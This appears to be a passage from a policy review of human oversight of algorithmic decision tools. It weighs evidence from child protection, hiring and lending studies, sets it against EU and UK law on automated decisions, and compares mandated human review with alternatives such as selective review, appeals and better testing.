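In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that the comparison with full automation is purely theoretical, because the county designed the tool for use with human supervision. They use data from 2010 to 2020 to compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and 6 points more likely when the two reports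 would have received the same score from the tool. The tool reduced these gaps by 3.3 and 3.1 points.

The gap in how often children were in foster care within three months also fell by 1.7 points, or about half. Most of the improvement came from high-risk reports, where investigation is often the default unless a worker overrides it. Such a default leaves workers less room to treat families with the same score differently. Mistakes in both directions became less common for both groups, judged by whether children later entered foster care. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

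A randomised trial in another American county offers some support. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams of social workers could see a risk score when reviewing the cases of 4,681 children. Teams without the score were 60 points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children with similar risk, while teams with the score investigated both groups at about the same rate.

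This result is dramatic, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The researchers found no sign that fewer investigations put low-risk Black children in greater danger, though they could easily have missed one in a sample this small. Among all children, access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21% without changing the total number of investigations.

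Grimon and Mills also estimate that automating the decisions would have led to disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income children. The workers' judgment helped prevent this, even though the score seems to have corrected one of the workers' own biases.

### Recruiters who cannot see gender

In the studies so far, the reviewers could usually see or guess which group a person belonged to. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a CV database that hides names, photos and gender. Since 2023, they have also received an AI-generated list of 100 candidates for each job, which they can use or ignore.

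In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men contacted, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

| Method | Women's contact rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the AI's list | 0.81 |
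| Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched | 0.85 |

The AI may have learned to favour men from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. When recruiters chose from its list, the ratio among the people they contacted was 0.79, better than among the AI's top candidates but worse than in an ordinary search. It was 0.88 among the extra candidates they found afterwards. Ratios also rose as recruiters looked more closely. When recruiters ignored the AI, the ratio was 0.69 for candidates they saw in search results and 0.81 for those they contacted.

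The comparison between recruiters who used the list and those who didn't is weak evidence that the AI helped. Recruiters chose when to look at the list, partly based on a job's industry and how hard it seemed to fill, so the two sets of jobs may differ. The ratio also compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, not just those qualified for the job, so it would fall below 1 if employers advertised more jobs in fields where most candidates are men. But occupation doesn't fully explain the result, because recruiters still favoured men within about 85% of job categories.

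### When review widens a gap and when it narrows one

Albright's judges and Cheng's child protection workers look like opposites partly because the researchers measured different gaps. Albright compared defendants with the same score. A tool that makes the same recommendation for everyone with a given score has no gap by this measure, so any gap must come from people overriding it. Cheng and colleagues compared all Black children with all white children. By that measure, the tool alone has a large gap because Black children have higher scores on average, and workers can narrow it simply by giving the score less weight.

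The same workers can therefore widen one gap and narrow the other. The estimates by Rittenhouse and colleagues imply that, even with the tool, Allegheny's workers were about 3 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same score. By Albright's measure, their discretion also works against Black families. Which measure to use depends largely on whether the score summarizes risk fairly. If a family has a high score because officials have watched it more closely, treating it the same as other families with that score perpetuates the earlier inequality.

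The effect of review also depends on what reviewers know beyond the score. Allegheny's workers had details of the current allegation and could judge whether an old record was still relevant. Kentucky's judges had only a few minutes on the phone. The professionals in the European experiment had no useful information beyond what the generic AI had already used. Reviewers who know little beyond a person's group and score are more likely to rely on their beliefs about the group.

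A score can also influence decisions too little to widen or narrow a gap much. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score shown to admissions officers at a selective American university. The two models put more than 70% of the 19,545 applications in different tenths of the ranking, but showing officers the more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. At a university like this, removing group information from the model would probably change few admissions decisions.

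When scores influence people's decisions, it matters who can see group membership. If a designer removes gender from a tool but leaves it on the form, the person reading the form could still apply mistaken beliefs about gender. Jobindex hides gender from recruiters, which gives them less opportunity to apply such beliefs, although a CV can still contain clues. Group membership can't be hidden this way from a judge who sees the defendant. If her beliefs about a group are mistaken, accurate information about that group may be more useful to her than a prediction that ignores group membership.

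## Laws that require a human decision, and the alternatives

Legislators often require human involvement to reduce the risk of unfair or mistaken automated decisions. A law can require a person to make every decision, to review a decision when somebody complains, or only to supervise the system as a whole. Xu's results on mandated review apply only to laws that require a person to decide every case.

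### What European law requires

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

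A bank can therefore comply by having an officer decide each loan application. If an exception applies, it can instead automate its decisions and offer a review to anyone who asks.

The European Commission has proposed loosening this rule. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Article 22 would become a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that human intervention could become a formality. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on the wider reform on October 21, 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come.

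Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. A July 2026 amendment postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

The amended text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it, and override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers must therefore be able to override a decision, but they do not have to make it, and they can reverse an output after the system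 has produced it. Researchers often treat Article 14 as a stricter rule that a human must make the final decision. Xu's model uses it this way, and in *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), Talia Gillis read the draft version similarly.

Only the article's last paragraph requires people to confirm each case. It covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

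For other systems, In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* describes oversight that covers only the overall pattern of decisions. For example, a company might check that an AI system that awards pay rises maintains a set level of parity, without examining any individual rise. This seems compatible with much of Article 14, but someone must still be able to step in when a particular decision looks wrong.

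Xu's theorem therefore does not show that the AI Act as a whole reduces welfare. It applies more directly to Article 22 when no exception is available, and to rules such as the Canadian directive that Gillis cites, which requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. A bank may also impose mandated review on itself by making its officers sign every decision, because this seems the safest way to comply with both European laws.

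### The case for requiring a human decision

If the aim is better outcomes for the people affected, the argument for a mandate has four premises:

1. The human knows something relevant that the system doesn't.
2. She uses this knowledge for the decision subject's benefit.
3. She interprets the system's output correctly.
4. She keeps paying attention.

Without private knowledge, meaning information the system lacks, even an ideal reviewer can only repeat what a well-designed system would have done. Allegheny's hotline workers had private knowledge because they had heard the calls. An institution can test for it by asking reviewers for their own estimates and checking whether these help predict outcomes beyond what the score already predicts. The loan specialists' estimates in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment did not. Knowing that the system has gone wrong also counts as private knowledge. The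 European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives the example of a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, though an attentive driver might have seen it.

Whether a reviewer benefits the person affected by a decision depends on her aims and her freedom to act on them. A loan officer works for the bank, so her job doesn't require her to protect the applicant. A reviewer with the right aims may still lack the power to help. The EDPS describes the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. "Benefit" also needs a definition, because few people would consider it a success if a judge released every defendant, even though all of them would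 benefit.

To help overseers interpret the output correctly, Article 14 requires that they be able to understand it and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. This may not be enough. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Radiologists who count the same evidence twice, as in the chest X-ray experiment, would need feedback on cases with known answers as well as a warning.

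Reviewers find it hardest to stay attentive when a system rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a tool makes one serious error in every 1,000 cases. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a day will see about one a week. If she catches half of these errors but wrongly changes 1% of the sound decisions, she introduces 20 new errors for each one she corrects. Her review does more good than harm only if the tool's serious errors are more than 20 times as harmful as hers. *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the Act has no rules on how long a person may spend overseeing a system.

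A reviewer with excellent information can do good despite some bias or inattention, so a mandate doesn't need every premise to hold in every case. But a law that covers every case assumes that the gains from review outweigh the losses overall, and the balance varies between jobs and even between colleagues.

### Green's critique

Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

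Green argues that such policies fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. For example, London police thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they really were. Explanations often don't help, because they can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Green also cites evidence that people keep deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check them.

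The policies also do harm because the promise of a human check makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

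Most of this critique fits the evidence on bail judges' overrides, but Green is too pessimistic in one respect. He argues that overseers face a nearly impossible task because they must check systems that predict better than they do. A less accurate person can still improve a more accurate tool's predictions if she has information the tool lacks.

Suppose a bank gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, and its tool's predicted chances of repayment are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 1. The tool alone is right 75% of the time. The loan officer's interviews are right 70% of the time, with errors independent of the tool's. If she knows this, she follows her interviews when the prediction is between 0.3 and 0.7 and the tool otherwise, and her decisions are right 79% of the time. But if she thinks her interviews are right 90% of the time, she follows them for every prediction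 between 0.1 and 0.9, and accuracy falls to 75%, no better than the tool alone. Green's evidence suggests that the overconfident officer is more typical, but an institution can measure whether its own officers are overconfident.

### Proof before adoption

Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, no matter how accurate the algorithms became.

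For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In other cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

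The agency would run these experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the tool, and would keep monitoring results after adopting it. It would publish its justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. Green models this process on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

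This proposal puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to introduce the tool and usually has the data. Its main weakness is that it treats human decisions without a tool as the safe default. Existing officials don't have to prove that they decide well, although some of them are noisy or biased. When social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial could see a risk score, fewer children went to hospital with injuries. A long approval process would have delayed that benefit. But their trial is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to collect.

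### Reasons that accuracy does not measure

Supporters of human decisions have reasons besides better predictions. Corrêa and colleagues argue that a person should be answerable for what an AI system does, because the system can't compensate a victim and the threat of liability doesn't deter it.

Naming a reviewer achieves this only if she could have prevented the harm. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation, and the vendors blamed the system's users. The chief had admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors deserved more of the blame because they had chosen to use or sell it. Responsibility is therefore a reason to hold someone with power over the system accountable, even if someone else signs each decision.

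People also need to be able to contest a decision. An applicant may want to explain that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. Someone must listen and be able to change the result, but that person need not have made the original decision. Article 22 provides for this by giving people the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision when it is automated.

Dignity is a stronger reason for a human to decide from the start. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains the article as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". This concern would remain even if the system were accurate. But an official who confirms a score after ten seconds hardly shows the person more respect than full automation would, so the argument supports having officials actually consider the case, which takes time.

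Corrêa and colleagues also point to empathy, giving the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability or cares for siblings at home. Part of the benefit comes from private information, which could also improve a prediction. The rest comes from the teacher's willingness to make allowances, which a system that only predicts grades would not make.

Some decisions also get their legitimacy from the person who makes them. The public gives judges authority to punish, and a more accurate automated system would not have that authority. This is a good reason to keep a judge in sentencing even if some accuracy is lost. The reason is much weaker for a small loan, because nobody gave the loan officer a public role. If a rule leads to 40 more wrong decisions per 1,000, anyone who defends it on these grounds should be willing to say so and able to explain to those 40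 people why the rule is worth it.

Protection against rare failures is a matter of accuracy, but it may not show up in average accuracy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three standards for effective oversight. Depending on the standard, the human must take over when the system fails, detect individual errors, or achieve better results with the system than either would alone. Studies in which people fail to beat the AI show that they miss the last and most demanding standard, not that they would be useless if the system broke down.

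The EDPS warns that an automated system may not detect a case it can't handle, so designers have to specify when it must pass control to a person. For example, a benefits system could refer a claim to a caseworker when someone's income records conflict with their declared income. Gaube and colleagues also recommend oversight at several levels. A radiologist might correct one patient's report while a developer watches for declining accuracy across thousands of patients. Similarly, a developer could discover a fault like the one in Allegheny's database without reviewing each family's case.

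### Comparing the alternatives

These reasons don't rule out alternatives to mandated review. The table uses the same example, in which the tool is right 75% of the time. Unless stated otherwise, the officer's interviews are right 70% of the time, but she thinks they are right 90% of the time.

| Rule | Share of cases a human decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool decides everything | 0% | 75% |
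| Officer decides everything with the tool | 100% | 75% |
| Tool decides confident cases, officer decides predictions from 0.3 to 0.7 | 40% | 79% |
| Officer hears appeals, which 60% of wrongly rejected and 20% of rightly rejected applicants make | 15% | 78% |
| Officer hears appeals from a random 30% of rejected applicants | 15% | 75% |
| Officer decides everything after learning how reliable her interviews are | 100% | 79% |
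| Better officer, right 80% of the time but still overconfident, decides everything | 100% | 83% |

Under these assumptions, several rules match or beat mandated review by this officer, some with much less human work. Other assumptions would change the numbers.

Automating only the cases where the tool is confident is the same rule as having a human review only the uncertain ones. This rule also worked best with the fact-checkers. Its main weakness is that the tool can be confident and wrong, and then no human sees the case. The bank could have someone check a random sample of automated decisions to catch these errors. The bank would also need an Article 22 exception for decisions made without a human.

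### Who bears the burden of uncertain cases

A tool is often less certain about people from groups that are rare in its training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses what this means under British law when a human decides every case with a tool's help. The tool can either withhold uncertain predictions (*selective abstention*) or show every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a yellow flag (*selective friction*).

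They measure uncertainty by *entropy*. For a predicted probability p, this is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when the predicted probability p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. A rule that withholds predictions with an entropy above 0.88 would withhold those between 0.3 and 0.7. This rule suits a bank with an action threshold of 0.5 but not one with a threshold of 0.9. An applicant with a 0.9 chance of repaying is the closest possible call for the second bank, but the entropy of that prediction is only 0.47, so the rule would not withhold it.

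Suppose 800 applicants belong to group A and 200 to group B, and the tool is uncertain about 20% of group A and 50% of group B. If it withholds its predictions in those cases, officers decide 160 cases from group A and 100 from group B without help. Group B makes up 20% of applicants but 38% of those who face a longer wait and whose outcome depends on which officer they get.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding predictions could be unlawful *indirect discrimination* under the Equality Act 2010, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A bank would have to show why it couldn't use a less harmful alternative, such as recalibrating the tool for the affected group or showing flagged predictions. They think *direct* discrimination is unlikely because entropy depends on many things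 besides group membership.

Public bodies have an additional duty to investigate. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex, and the court did not require proof that it was biased.

Sargeant and colleagues consider flags legally safer because everyone goes through the same process and the officer still sees the prediction. But they don't claim that flags lead to better decisions. An officer might use a flag on a favourable prediction as an excuse to reject someone she is prejudiced against. They cite Angelova and colleagues' study as evidence that lenders' overrides are often no better than random, but that study was about bail judges. Whether loan officers react the same way is an open question.

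More human review can also benefit the group that receives more of it. If officers in the example are right 10 percentage points more often than the tool on uncertain cases, giving them these cases raises accuracy by 2 points in group A and 5 in group B. If they are right 10 points less often, accuracy falls by the same amounts. Either way, the delay affects group B more. Withholding the prediction may also lose little information, since the fact-checkers gained almost nothing from seeing the AI's score on uncertain statements.

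British data protection law also gives organisations an incentive to add a human reviewer. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, they may generally make solely automated decisions if they give people information and a chance to object, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. These safeguards don't apply to a decision with "meaningful human involvement", so a bank could add a reviewer and no longer have to offer applicants these rights. If the reviewer is biased, applicants may face worse decisions as well as losing the safeguards, although they could still sue for discrimination.

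### Appeals, better reviewers and written reasons

Review on appeal can use what only the affected person knows. In the table, appeals help when applicants who would repay the loan are more likely to appeal, because the officer then sees a better mix of cases. Random appeals don't help. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that a wrong decision may do harm before anyone corrects it. A family that loses its benefits may not be able to wait two months. Appeals also correct only wrongful refusals, since nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received. They work best when a delay does little harm, the notice explains how to appeal, and the reviewer can consider new evidence.

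Selecting better reviewers gives the largest gain in the table, but an institution has to identify them first, and even Angelova and colleagues couldn't reliably identify the best bail judges. A bank with thousands of decisions per officer might do better, at least for the loans it approves.

Training can correct overconfidence if it gives people regular feedback on their own cases. Green also mentions having people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice, which has improved results in some experiments. This takes more time, and people may stick to their first answer.

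Requiring reasons for overrides gives auditors a record, but it can discourage good overrides, as the form did in the earlier loan officer example. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording reasons for agreeing with the tool as well as for disagreeing. If both take equal effort, the paperwork no longer discourages overrides. But this adds paperwork, including in the many cases where nobody has anything useful to write. Kentucky's judges could satisfy a requirement for reasons with the words "flight risk", so short answers may reveal little.

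### Testing the human and the tool together

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can establish that a stop button exists and that a reviewer has authority to use it, but not whether she would press it at the right time.

In the ECGI article, Gillis argues that regulators who require a human decision should assess the human and the algorithm together. Many existing rules require tests of the algorithm's error rates and bias as if its output were the final decision. The example of the group-blind tool showed that an algorithm can pass such a test and still widen the gap between groups once a person uses it.

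Good tests need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 79% accuracy, a bank would need about 1,700 decisions under each system, and more if a few officers made most of them. It would also need cases with known outcomes, which usually means loans it approved in the past. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) suggests that oversight should be proportionate to risk. The same principle could apply to testing, with a court testing much more than a shop that offers small instalment plans.

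Ordinary tests are also poor at measuring protection against rare failures. If a tool breaks down once in 10,000 decisions, a test of 3,400 decisions has a 71% chance of including no breakdowns. An institution that wants human reviewers mainly for emergencies should therefore simulate emergencies, for example by giving reviewers practice cases in which the tool has received blank records or confused two people. It can then compare the number of faults the reviewers catch with the number an automatic check of the inputs would catch.
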